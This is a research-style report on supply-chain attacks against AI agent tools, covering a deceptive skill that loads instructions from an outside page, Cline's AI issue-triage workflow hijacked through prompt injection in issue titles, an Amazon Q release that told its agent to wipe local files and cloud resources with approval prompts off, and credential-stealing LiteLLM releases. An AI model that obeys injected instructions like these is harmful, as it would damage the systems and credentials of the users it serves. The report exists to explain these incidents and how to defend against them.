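One scanner outside AIR's list did flag a very similar skill on ClawHub, another skill registry. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) records a verdict of "suspicious", with medium confidence, on 19 April, about two weeks before brand-landingpage appeared on skills.sh. The scanner uses a language model to compare a skill's instructions with its declared needs. It found that the agent might install an SDK from a source the registry entry did not specify, and that the skill needed an access key the entry did not mention. The verdict came with advice to users to verify where the SDK came from.

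The text in Implexa's *brand-landingpage* appears to be that skill. Its setup instructions match those in AIR's file almost word for word, but its documentation links go to a different domain that also imitates Google's product name. No public evidence establishes that AIR published it. The ClawHub skill names the setting that holds the user's access key, and the scanner flagged that the registry entry did not declare this setting. The later file identifies the setting only "as named in the docs". The change removed a detail that the scanner had caught and let the outside page determine which secret the agent should look for.

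ClawHub's verdict shows that a scanner could detect risk in the setup instructions. But the scanner did not identify the imitation domain, and it judged the instructions to be within the skill's stated purpose. Its objections would apply to any legitimate skill that installs a library without declaring it, so a registry that blocked skills on these grounds would block many good ones.

### How far the experiment reached

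AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* says nobody has independently confirmed these claims or AIR's statement that it could have taken full control of every agent. AIR had a commercial reason to report a large number, since its report ends by promoting a managed marketplace for skills.

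Public catalogues provide a partial check.

| Catalogue | Installs shown | Repository stars shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Plugin Marketplace, June 2026 | 25,400 | 36,200 |
| Vibe Index, late July 2026 | 30,624 | none |
| skills.sh, a later count | 39,900 | 42,300 |

The first row comes from Claude Code Plugin Marketplace's *Brand Landingpage*, a listing in a catalogue unconnected with Anthropic, and predates AIR's report. It confirms that the skill was widely installed and that the repository's stars appeared beside its name. The install count is also very close to AIR's figure of 26,000 agents. According to The Hacker News, AIR counted agents by the email addresses they sent back, which an agent would do only if somebody used the skill after AIR had changed the page. If both numbers are right and cover the same people, almost everyone who installed the skill also ran it after the change,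 which seems unlikely for a tool people found through an advertisement. AIR may have reported installs as agents, or the catalogue may have missed installs made by other routes and the two figures match by chance.

Anyone can therefore check the skill's existence, text, place in the repository and approximate number of installs. AIR is the only source for the changed page, the returned addresses and the corporate accounts. The Hacker News considers the method sound regardless of the numbers, partly because the security firm Trail of Bits had bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

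Hoppe found the skill's file still in the repository on 23 September, three months after AIR had publicly explained how the skill worked. Vibe Index's *brand-landingpage* (2026) and skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) suggest that people kept installing it over the summer, if the two catalogues count installs in the same way. Whoever owns the documentation domain can still decide what agents using the skill read there. AIR shows no sign of wanting to harm them, but the domain's registration could lapse, and a stranger could then buy the domain.

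### Time of check and time of use

Programmers have long called this kind of weakness a gap between time of check and time of use. In the classic case, a program with high privileges checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens it. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to a protected one. The check was correct when the program made it, but it doesn't apply to the file the program opens. The usual remedy is to make sure both steps act on the same object.

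The gap may last a fraction of a second in the classic case. For AIR's skill it could last weeks, since skills.sh first recorded the skill on 2 May, 51 days before AIR published its report. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that criminals have used such delays too, in a campaign on skills.sh where they copied existing skills and left them clean until the download counts had grown.

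A hash ties approval to specific content, but only to the content that somebody chose to hash:

| Case | What changed | Hash of the installed files | Hash of the tool definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Code in a new version | Changes | Stays the same |
| Invariant Labs' server | Description at the second launch | Stays the same | Changes |
| AIR's skill | A web page outside the skill | Stays the same | Does not apply |

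A reviewer who started Invariant Labs' server once and read its tool list would have approved it. Reading the source code would have revealed the change, because a local server has to contain both descriptions and the rule for switching between them. A company cannot read the code of a server that runs on the publisher's machine, so its reviewer could only compare the descriptions at every connection. Even this might fail if the reviewer connected from a separate test account. Invariant Labs points out that an attacker could activate the harmful description only briefly, or only for a chosen group of users.

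AIR's skill called for a different check. When the maintainers reviewed the submission, the file was clean and the linked page was genuine, so the only sign of a problem was who owned the domain. To catch it, a reviewer had to look up where Google publishes the Stitch documentation and notice that the skill linked elsewhere.

Even if the page's owner was honest, the page could later change hands or be taken over by an attacker. Many skill authors also choose the pages they cite carelessly. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security firm Manifold found 349 skills citing placeholder domains, the made-up addresses that writers use in examples, which redirected visitors to scams. The sites showed the redirects only to certain visitors, a practice called cloaking, and Manifold observed them on macOS. A scanner that rechecked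 every link daily from a Linux server might have missed them.

A reviewer could instead have asked the author to remove the dependence on the page. The skill could name Google's official package at a fixed version and include a copy of the documentation. Any later change would then pass through the repository, where someone could compare it with the earlier text. The ClawHub scanner's advice to specify an explicit and trusted source for the SDK was a step in this direction. But copied documentation goes out of date, which is the reason given in the skill for consulting the live page.

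The remaining option is to check at the time of use. Ory, which sells such checks, proposes in *From Static Skill Scans to Runtime Agent Control* that a landing-page skill be allowed to read a project folder and create files but not run arbitrary commands without approval. That rule would have stopped AIR's script whatever the page said. But the legitimate version of the skill also needs to install a library, so a company would have to install it beforehand or have a person approve that command. That person would have to judge whether the software really comes from Google, the question the maintainers missed. Ory also acknowledges that its product lets actions proceed when its service is unreachable.

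## Cline and Amazon Q: unauthorised releases of official coding agents

In the cases so far, a careful user could have found a clue by checking where the component came from. Postmark had not published postmark-mcp, and Google did not own the web address in AIR's skill. That check would not have helped with version 2.3.0 of Cline or version 1.84.0 of Amazon Q, two coding agents that write, edit and run software on a developer's machine. Both releases appeared under the maker's own name in the usual place, but outsiders had tampered with them through the automated systems that the makers used to build and publish their products.

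Cline's developers and Amazon both work in public on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue to report a bug or request a feature, or submit a pull request to propose a code change. Maintainers decide what to accept, but automated jobs often handle a submission first, for example by sorting the issue or by building and testing the proposed code. Other automated jobs package and publish the finished software, using stored secrets such as publishing tokens. If a stranger's submission can run commands in one of these jobs and reach the secrets from there, the stranger can publish a release without a maintainer accepting anything.

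### An assistant that read every bug report

Programmers use Cline as an extension to editors such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code), or from the command line through an npm package called the Cline CLI. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a GitHub workflow (an automated job) to triage new issues. When somebody opened an issue, the workflow started Claude, which analysed the issue and responded. According to *Post-mortem*, the company's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands.

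The workflow put the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions, which allowed prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is processing. The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness in late December and tested it on a copy of the repository. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that a title posing as a technical note got Claude to install a package of his choosing in every attempt. The package's install script ran immediately, so Claude had no chance to see what the script did.

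Taking over this workflow did not by itself give an attacker Cline's publishing tokens. The workflow could read the source code and reply to issues but could not change the code, and the only secret it could reach directly was the key for Cline's Claude account. But it shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub's workflows reuse to save time, with the workflows that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could replace the cached files with altered ones. At about two in the morning (UTC), a nightly workflow would load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

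Those nightly tokens could also publish Cline's main releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two catalogues of editor extensions, tie a token to a publisher rather than a single extension. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for the nightly and ordinary versions of its CLI. Khan recommended publishing nightly versions under separate names and accounts, and letting the triage assistant read files but not run arbitrary commands. Rizwan concluded that giving a language model a shell in such a workflow effectively gives one to every GitHub user.

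### The reports and the wrong token

Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, to the chief executive on 18 January and to the company again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes, 50 days after adding it and 39 days after Khan's first report.

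Cline then replaced its publishing credentials for the two extension catalogues, but on npm somebody deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The company checked npm's token page for organisations, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked, and Khan passed the message on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token and that an audit of all releases since December had found nothing unauthorised. A later file-by-file comparison supports the audit, but Cline was wrong about the tokens. It later conceded to Khan that it should have investigated more carefully.

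### What version 2.3.0 installed

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the Cline CLI. The program was byte-for-byte identical to version 2.2.3, and the package differed only in its version number and an added install script. The script installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own machines and for which ClawHub supplies skills. npm still ran install scripts by default at the time, so installing Cline or updating it to this version was enough to install OpenClaw too.

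Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later. This ended the window of about eight hours that The Hacker News and Cline both report. However, deprecating a version on npm only attaches a warning to it, and Plate (2026), a researcher at the security vendor Endor Labs, noted that the package's files were still available. Once 2.4.0 was out, people who installed the newest version were safe, but a project whose lock file had recorded 2.3.0 could still have received it. Tools that check a project's packages against a public list of known problems could not flag 2.3.0 until later, since the OSV entry, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), is dated 19 February.

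StepSecurity, which sells protection for build systems, counted roughly 4,000 downloads in the eight hours. As with postmark-mcp, this is not a count of people. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which is better evidence that the script ran on real machines.

Plate rated the overall impact as low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service. Cline took the same view. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, a firm that sells security for AI agents, disagreed. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), he called the breach as serious as a breach can be. The two views are compatible, because Plate was judging what the release did, while Bargury was judging what its publisher could have done. The script ran with the user's permissions and could as easily have fetched a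 credential stealer. It also requested the newest version of OpenClaw, so whether the payload was harmless depended on another project that neither Cline nor its users had chosen.

Cline says it now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing, keeps no long-lived npm tokens, and attaches provenance attestations to versions from 2.4.0 onwards. Plate, however, says the maintainers had already set up trusted publishing before the attack, and the attacker bypassed it with a long-lived token. He told users to watch for attestations that suddenly disappear, which would have helped here only if earlier versions had them. Trusted publishing offers little protection while an old token still works, so Plate also urged maintainers to disable publishing by token.

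### Who published it

Nobody has publicly identified the person behind version 2.3.0. Before publishing his findings, Khan noticed that several of Cline's nightly workflows had failed between 31 January and 3 February. The failures were characteristic of Cacheract, his open-source tool for demonstrating attacks on the cache. It appeared to him that someone had tampered with Cline's cache, perhaps with his tool, but he could not tell whether they had got in through the triage assistant.

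Bargury used an AI tool for security investigations to search a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January. Its title contained injected instructions that closely resembled Khan's. Bargury thinks the attacker found Khan's trial titles in the public copy of the repository where Khan had run his tests. The titles had been visible there since 2 January. Khan's article cannot have been the source, because it appeared twelve days after the issue.

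He attributes both the token theft and the later release, with high confidence, to the account that opened this issue. He believes its owner was a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in return for rewards. The account had also targeted a test repository of the software company New Relic shortly before, and a harmless payload would be consistent with a demonstration.

The archive is good evidence that this account attacked Cline's triage workflow, but the rest is inference. Bargury could not recover the script that the injected instructions were meant to run, and nothing he published ties the account to the npm upload almost three weeks later. A bounty hunter would also have had little to gain from installing software on strangers' machines. The anonymous email of 10 February may have come from the same person or from someone else who had obtained the token. The Hacker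 News calls the culprit unknown but presents Khan's sequence as established fact, whereas Khan writes that the publisher was "presumably" whoever had exploited the same weakness.

### Amazon Q: a pull request that exposed a credential

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In July 2025 an outsider put a destructive instruction into version 1.84.0 of its VS Code extension. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported the attack on 23 July. The hacker claimed to have simply submitted a pull request and received "admin credentials on a silver platter", as quoted in SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). Some commentators took this to mean that Amazon had accepted the pull request.

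AWS (2025) gives a different account in a bulletin on CodeBuild, its own service, which it uses to build and test software. When a project builds pull requests automatically, the submitted code runs inside the build environment and could read its memory, which held the token that CodeBuild used to access the project's GitHub repository. The attacker extracted the token for two repositories, one of which contained the Amazon Q extension. The pull request only had to be built for this to work, so no maintainer had to accept it.

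AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) acknowledges that the stolen token was "inappropriately scoped", which let the attacker write to the repository. The release process then automatically included the attacker's code in version 1.84.0. A read-only token would have been almost useless to the attacker because the source code was already public.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces the attack through public GitHub records. On Sunday 13 July, the attacker saved the harmful prompt outside the main branch, in a file that looked like a backup. Twenty minutes later, the attacker changed the packaging script on the main branch to fetch this file and put it into the extension. The new code ran only in production builds, which hid it during testing. The attacker copied the commit message from another contributor's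 unrelated fix, so the change looked routine in the project's history.

### What the inserted text told the agent to do

When a user started the extension, the added code tried to launch Amazon Q's separate command-line agent, with approval prompts switched off, and give it instructions in English. The instructions were to return the computer to a near-factory state and keep working until this was done, which meant deleting the user's files and settings, then using AWS's command-line tool to delete whatever the user kept in Amazon's cloud. The code itself contained almost no destructive logic, so a scanner looking for disk-wiping code would have found only a command that started one of Amazon's own programs.

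AWS inspected the code and concluded that a syntax error had stopped it from executing, but other reports seem to contradict this. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) mentions people who said the code had run without causing harm, and The Stack reported that the faulty prompt was visibly executing on customers' machines. Tenable's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-8217*, reconciles the accounts: the injected code did run when the extension started, but the error made its call to the agent fail. The hacker said the defect was deliberate and the aim was to see whether Amazon would publicly admit to bad security.

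AWS concluded from the code that no customer had lost anything. It published a hash of the 1.84.0 file, so anyone who kept a copy can confirm that it is the right one and look for the error. Corey Quinn, an AWS specialist quoted by The Stack, doubted that the company could know there were no losses. The instructions told the agent to log its deletions in a file on the user's own computer, which AWS could not see. His objection would be serious if AWS had relied on monitoring rather than the code.

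Bargury, also in The Stack, asked AWS to release the pull request used to extract the token, and to say what else the token could access and how long AWS's repositories had been exposed. Someone with that access could have made a less noticeable change elsewhere. Zenity Labs had searched GitHub's archive for the pull request under the attacker's known account name and found nothing. According to The Stack, AWS appeared to be deleting public traces of the attack.

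### A day and a half on release, and four days of silence

Version 1.84.0 came out at 20:29 UTC on 17 July and the clean version 1.85.0 at 03:58 on 19 July, according to GitHub timestamps that Zenity Labs collected. The harmful version was therefore the current one for about 31 and a half hours. Toulas dates the clean version to 24 July, a day after researchers alerted Amazon, but the timestamps are better evidence. They suggest that AWS had removed the code four days before the public heard of it. Three people reviewed the change that removed the code, which Zenity Labs found unusual for the project.

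AWS published its first bulletin on the evening of 23 July, hours after 404 Media's article. It said that someone had "attempted" a modification and that the issue had not affected any end users. Two days later, AWS acknowledged in the bulletin that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension. McLaughlin wrote in The Information that if the hacker wanted to find out whether Amazon would own up, AWS failed the test.

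Nobody has published the number of people who received version 1.84.0. Press reports cited more than 964,000 installations, but that is the extension's total since it first appeared on the marketplace. VS Code updates extensions automatically by default, which would have spread the harmful version quickly and then replaced it just as quickly. AWS also withdrew 1.84.0 from distribution so that nobody could install that specific version.

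### Where a person could have stopped the releases

| | Cline CLI 2.3.0 | Amazon Q extension 1.84.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | An issue (probable) | A pull request |
| What automation did with it | Passed the title to Claude, which could run commands | Built and ran the submitted code |
| Credential exposed | Token for publishing to npm | Token for changing the source code |
| Place of the malicious change | The published package only | The source repository |
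| Time as the current version | About 8 hours | About 31.5 hours |

In both cases, the outsider's content reached users without needing approval from anyone at the company. Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but this was a step in Cline's own workflow, and anyone who held the npm token could publish without that approval.

AWS had more opportunity to catch the attack, because the altered packaging script was in a public repository for four days before the release. A reviewer comparing it with the previous version would have seen new lines that downloaded a file only for production. Matt Moore, chief technology officer of the security firm Chainguard, told The Stack that strong branch protections might have made the attack impossible. Such protections can prevent any account, including an automated one, from changing the main line of code without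 another person's approval.

The cases also differ in whether comparing the release with its source code would have exposed the attack. Cline's package contained an install script that was not in its source. Amazon Q's release was built from a repository that already contained the attacker's code, so a provenance attestation would have been accurate but would not have revealed the attack.

Moore argued that AI was only the bait in the Amazon case, and the break-in supports this, since it required a badly protected credential but no language model. At Cline, the attacker probably got in through the model. The model's role was still similar to CodeBuild's in the Amazon case, because both systems ran a stranger's input on a machine from which the stranger could reach a credential. Projects have long known that running code from a pull request can be dangerous. An issue contains only text, and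 accepting one from anybody was fairly safe until a project connected it to an agent with shell access.

AWS has since made it harder for builds to read CodeBuild's memory, but warned that submitted code can still reach anything else in the build environment. It advised customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically and suggested, among other measures, a filter that admits only trusted users. But AWS (2026) disclosed that the filters on four of its own repositories had inadequate rules for recognising trusted accounts. According to ITPro's *An AWS CodeBuild vulnerability could've caused supply chain chaos*, researchers at the security firm Wiz created thousands of GitHub accounts until one passed the filter. They then extracted the credentials of an account with administrator rights over several AWS repositories. The researchers reported the flaw promptly, and AWS said that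 no inappropriate code had entered the affected repositories. Wiz also points out that attackers had used a similar memory technique against tj-actions/changed-files, a component of GitHub workflows, so the method is not limited to Amazon's service.

Cline removed the AI triage workflow, which had shell access, and stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It limited future automation of this kind to read-only access. When staff retire a credential, they must now test that it no longer works instead of relying on a management page, as they did before.

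## LiteLLM, MemOS and Microsoft's agent framework: hijacked releases of agent libraries

Someone published version 2.3.0 of Cline using only a stolen npm token. Five weeks later, the hacking group TeamPCP also used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that many AI agents depend on. The group had obtained the token by compromising a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build system. The malicious versions collected credentials from the machines they reached, and attackers could use some of those credentials in further attacks.

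LiteLLM lets a program use more than 100 language models through one common format. Developers load it as a library or run it as a gateway, a server that forwards a whole company's requests to AI providers. The security firm Wiz reported in *Three's a Crowd* (2026) that LiteLLM was present in 36% of the cloud environments in its data. Some of these installations were not deliberate, because agent frameworks and MCP servers often install LiteLLM as a dependency.

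### From a security scanner to a publishing token

Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March 2026, TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts to release a malicious version, 0.69.4. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub workflows, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). A git tag labels one particular state of the code, and anyone with sufficient access can move it to another. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the moved tags pointed to the malicious release. A project that requested an old version of trivy-action by its tag could therefore receive the attacker's code without changing anything.

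LiteLLM used Trivy to check its own software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), attribute the theft to three weaknesses in their build system, which ran on the CircleCI service. The system downloaded Trivy without pinning a version. It kept long-lived credentials for PyPI and two Docker registries in environment variables, which are settings that programs in the same environment can read. It also ran every build step in one environment, so Trivy had the same access to these credentials as the step that published releases.

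Trivy is a scanner and doesn't need a publishing token. If LiteLLM had run it in a separate environment, there would have been no PyPI credential there for the malicious version to steal, even if Trivy wasn't pinned. Pinning Trivy to a hash would probably have kept the malicious version out.

On the day of the attack, someone appeared to have taken over a maintainer's account. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, had discovered the malware and reported it publicly on GitHub. At 13:03 UTC, an update to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) noted that the project owner's account had closed the report as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots were flooding the discussion. It concluded that LiteLLM's author was "very likely fully compromised". The overview in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also mentions a possibly compromised PyPI account,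 alongside the explanation involving Trivy.

PyPI's later *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the malicious releases to an API token exposed through Trivy, and Dholakia and Jaff reach the same conclusion about their own build system. The attacker needed only the token to publish, because the uploads went straight to PyPI and bypassed LiteLLM's release procedure. However, the closed GitHub report suggests that the attacker also controlled an owner's GitHub account. BoostSecurity Labs report that investigators looked at Dholakia's account as a possible link in the attack, but neither PyPI nor the two executives explain how anyone might have got into it.

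### Two versions, thirteen minutes apart

LiteLLM version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI on 24 March and version 1.82.8 followed within 13 minutes, according to Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Both contained a credential stealer that searched for cloud keys, database passwords and the keys developers use to log in to servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's name. The malware could also spread through Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run a company's software, and install a backdoor.

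The two versions differed in when this code ran. In 1.82.7, it was in a gateway file and ran when a program imported that part of LiteLLM, according to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Version 1.82.8 kept that code and added a .pth startup file, so any Python program in the same environment would also run the malware.

This matters most for people who received LiteLLM as a dependency. If an agent framework installs it to support a provider that the user never selects, the code in 1.82.7 might never run, but the startup file in 1.82.8 would run as soon as the user opened any Python tool in that environment. A malicious release of the library for Mistral's AI models, mistralai 2.4.6, had the narrower reach in May 2026, because its malware ran only when a program imported the library (LiteLLM, 2026).

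Malware in a startup file is also more likely to run when there is something worth stealing. An automated build may load its cloud password only for the final step, when it deploys the finished software. Malware that runs on import has to be imported by the program that performs that step. Malware in a startup file needs only some Python process to start during that step, and build systems start many of them.

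Willison (2026) writes in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing this version was enough to trigger the malware, and PyPI also describes it as running on install. A .pth file actually takes effect when Python next starts, though on a developer's computer that may be only seconds later. Disabling install scripts would not have helped, because the attack didn't use one.

### The bug that exposed the malware

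Each time Python started, the attackers' startup file launched the malware in a new Python process. That process ran the same file and launched another, and the processes multiplied until the machine ran out of memory. Programmers call this a fork bomb. Snyk consider it accidental, since a credential stealer works best when nobody notices it.

McMahon's computer became unresponsive shortly after Python started. The crash happened inside the code editor Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). An MCP plugin had installed LiteLLM without his intending it, according to a responder's account published by HackerNoon (2026). He traced the problem to the new package and found the startup file. News of his discovery spread through Reddit and Hacker News within an hour of publication.

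The bug probably made the attack much shorter. Version 1.82.7 was released thirteen minutes before 1.82.8 and contained the same stealer without the startup file, but FutureSearch did not announce that it was malicious until 12:30 UTC, in an update to a report about 1.82.8. If the attackers had stopped after the first version, they might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Other researchers were also looking for TeamPCP's next target. BoostSecurity Labs describes a search that started from a clue about a project with more than 35,000 GitHub stars. Rami McCarthy, a researcher at Wiz, identified LiteLLM and published an analysis of the malware within hours. He might have found the attack without McMahon's crash, though perhaps later.

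### Forty minutes or five hours

Accounts of how long people could install the two versions differ by a factor of eight.

| Account | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's incident summary | 10:39 | Quarantine, no time given | About 40 minutes |
| PyPI | No time given | Quarantine, no time given | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Wiz | About 8:30 | Quarantine at 11:25 | About 2 hours 55 minutes |
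| LiteLLM's advice to users | 10:39 | 16:00 | 5 hours 21 minutes |

The longest period, five hours, runs until about 16:00, by which time LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the files. This is longer than the actual exposure window, because PyPI had already quarantined the package, which prevented people from installing it. It is still a sensible period for a cautious user to search.

PyPI's figure for the time from upload to quarantine is the best available, because the registry received the uploads and the reports and imposed the quarantine itself. PyPI says the first user report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine 1 hour 12 minutes after that report. These add up to a minute less than its total, presumably because of rounding. LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes would mean that the quarantine came before the first report.

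The download numbers support PyPI too. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions during the attack and estimated that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. Over the two periods, the usual traffic would have been:

- 1,700 × 40 minutes = 68,000 installations
- 1,700 × 152 minutes = 258,400 installations

The first total is smaller than the number of malicious downloads. If the malicious versions had been available for only 40 minutes, nearly 3,000 people or machines a minute would have had to install LiteLLM, and all of them would have had to receive a malicious version. With PyPI's duration, the malicious versions account for 46% of normal traffic, which agrees with PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installations did not pin a version and fetched the newest one.

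The clock times remain unsettled. Counting two hours and 32 minutes from LiteLLM's start time of 10:39 puts the quarantine at 13:11, but Wiz puts it at 11:25. LiteLLM's short figure may come from counting from its own start time to about the quarantine time Wiz gives, since the two are 46 minutes apart. LiteLLM published scripts, contributed by a user, that search a company's build records for the malicious versions, by default from 8:00 to 12:44 UTC. If the quarantine came at 13:11, a company using the default would miss almost the last half hour.

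InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gave a lower download count, more than 40,000, shortly before PyPI published its total. It refers to downloads of "a compromised version", so the count may cover only one of the two compromised versions. Both figures include downloads by automated build systems, so neither is a count of people. These systems are worthwhile targets too, since many hold the credentials for publishing or deploying software.

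The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway and everything it needs, because the image pinned its dependencies and did not use the malicious PyPI packages. LiteLLM later compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the matching source code and found them clean. The same comparison would have exposed versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, because their malicious code was not in the GitHub repository, as with Cline 2.3.0.

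### Telnyx and the chain of stolen credentials

Three days after the LiteLLM attack, malicious versions of Telnyx's Python package appeared on PyPI. The package lets programs use Telnyx's telephone and messaging services. Datadog Security Labs identifies the malicious releases as 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 and places them in the same campaign as the LiteLLM attack.

PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine the Telnyx releases, more than an hour longer than it took for LiteLLM, even though the Telnyx quarantine was automatic. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a group of trusted researchers, and reports with enough combined weight trigger a quarantine without staff action. The process still depended on people finding and reporting the malware. The first report came after 1 hour 45 minutes, and the quarantine followed 1 hour 57 minutes later. Users filed 13 reports about LiteLLM, perhaps because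 it was more popular and its 1.82.8 release crashed machines.

PyPI attributes the compromises of both LiteLLM and Telnyx to the exposure through Trivy. On that account, Telnyx's publishing token was stolen in that earlier theft, not by LiteLLM's malware. Akamai (2026) reports that Telnyx then adopted trusted publishing.

According to PyPI, such a campaign can sustain itself by stealing credentials. Malware in a popular package searches developers' computers and build systems for PyPI or GitHub tokens. The attackers can use each token to alter another package, which reaches more developers, and the cycle continues as long as it yields useful credentials. An attacker who publishes a new package under a misleading name, as with postmark-mcp, has to persuade people to install it, whereas an attacker with a stolen token can reach people who already trust the package.

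TeamPCP seems to have chosen its targets for this purpose. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* quotes researchers at the security vendor Endor Labs, who said the campaign had by then spread across five distribution channels: GitHub Actions, Docker Hub, npm, OpenVSX and PyPI. Its targets included Trivy and KICS, Checkmarx's configuration-file scanner. Security scanners often have access to an organisation's secrets, and companies run them automatically on most of their projects. Endor Labs attributed the LiteLLM attack to TeamPCP because the infrastructure and methods matched those of the group's earlier attacks.

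Stolen credentials can keep working long after the malicious package is gone if nobody replaces them. In August 2026, the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive taken in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A second firm, CloudSEK, counted almost as many exposed organisations. A domain in the archive doesn't prove that attackers entered that company's systems, because the data may have come from an employee's or supplier's computer.

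### Why these libraries hold so many keys

A gateway such as LiteLLM has to hold secrets to do its job. It receives a request from an employee or agent, selects a model and forwards the request with a key that the provider will accept. A company keeps at least one such key in the gateway for each provider it uses, often along with the password to a database of users and spending. Malware in a library that needs no secrets, such as one that formats dates, could still steal those of the program that uses it.

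Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists what an attacker can obtain from a machine running a LiteLLM gateway. Provider keys in configuration files are in plain text. Those in the database are encrypted, but the key that decrypts them is on the same machine. If the company also uses LiteLLM to connect agents to tools, the attacker can get tokens for the connected accounts, such as one for a customer database. Obsidian Security, which sells protection for such accounts, describes an attacker who breaks in through flaws in LiteLLM, but malicious code in an official release could reach the same keys and tokens.

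On 18 March 2026, days before the malicious releases, LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy request authorization headers into its logs. These headers contain the sender's key in readable form, so anyone with access to the logs could have used the key.

A gateway lets a company keep its real provider keys in one place, limit spending and cut off an employee who leaves. If every team kept its own copy of the keys, some would end up in old scripts and on forgotten laptops, and nobody would know whom to warn when one leaked. But keeping the keys together also makes the loss larger when someone compromises the gateway.

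Intruders have also broken into LiteLLM gateways exposed to the internet, probably through known flaws rather than a malicious release (Microsoft, 2026). They collected secrets from the running program, copied data from its database and installed software that mined cryptocurrency. Stolen access to AI models is also worth money, because the thief can run them for free on someone else's account.

### The second LiteLLM attack

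LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases now went through a private repository and trusted publishing, LiteLLM signed its Docker images, and only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. The process no longer stored a PyPI token that a compromised scanner could steal. On 21 October 2026, the new system built and signed a malicious version, 1.107.0, and published it on PyPI and the Docker registries.

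The attack began in May, when somebody put a configuration file in a public repository, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which summarises the company's analysis. The file contained the master key to an installation of LiteLLM's experimental agent platform. The team noticed the error and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Cline had made a similar mistake in February, when it deleted the wrong npm token.

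On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform. The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could submit pull requests. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and was not limited to that task, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. The attacker then ran workflows that extracted similar tokens from two engineers.

Publishing should still have required the office laptop, but earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, which let them deliver urgent fixes to customers every day. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Requiring two people to agree protects against one dishonest or careless employee, but not against an outsider who controls both accounts.

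Early reports by Help Net Security and IT-Administrator gave a different account, repeating LiteLLM's early belief that the tokens came from the logs of an internal gateway, where they appeared in Claude Code's responses. LiteLLM later warned that parts of its early updates were inaccurate or incomplete, and named its 23 October analysis as the definitive account.

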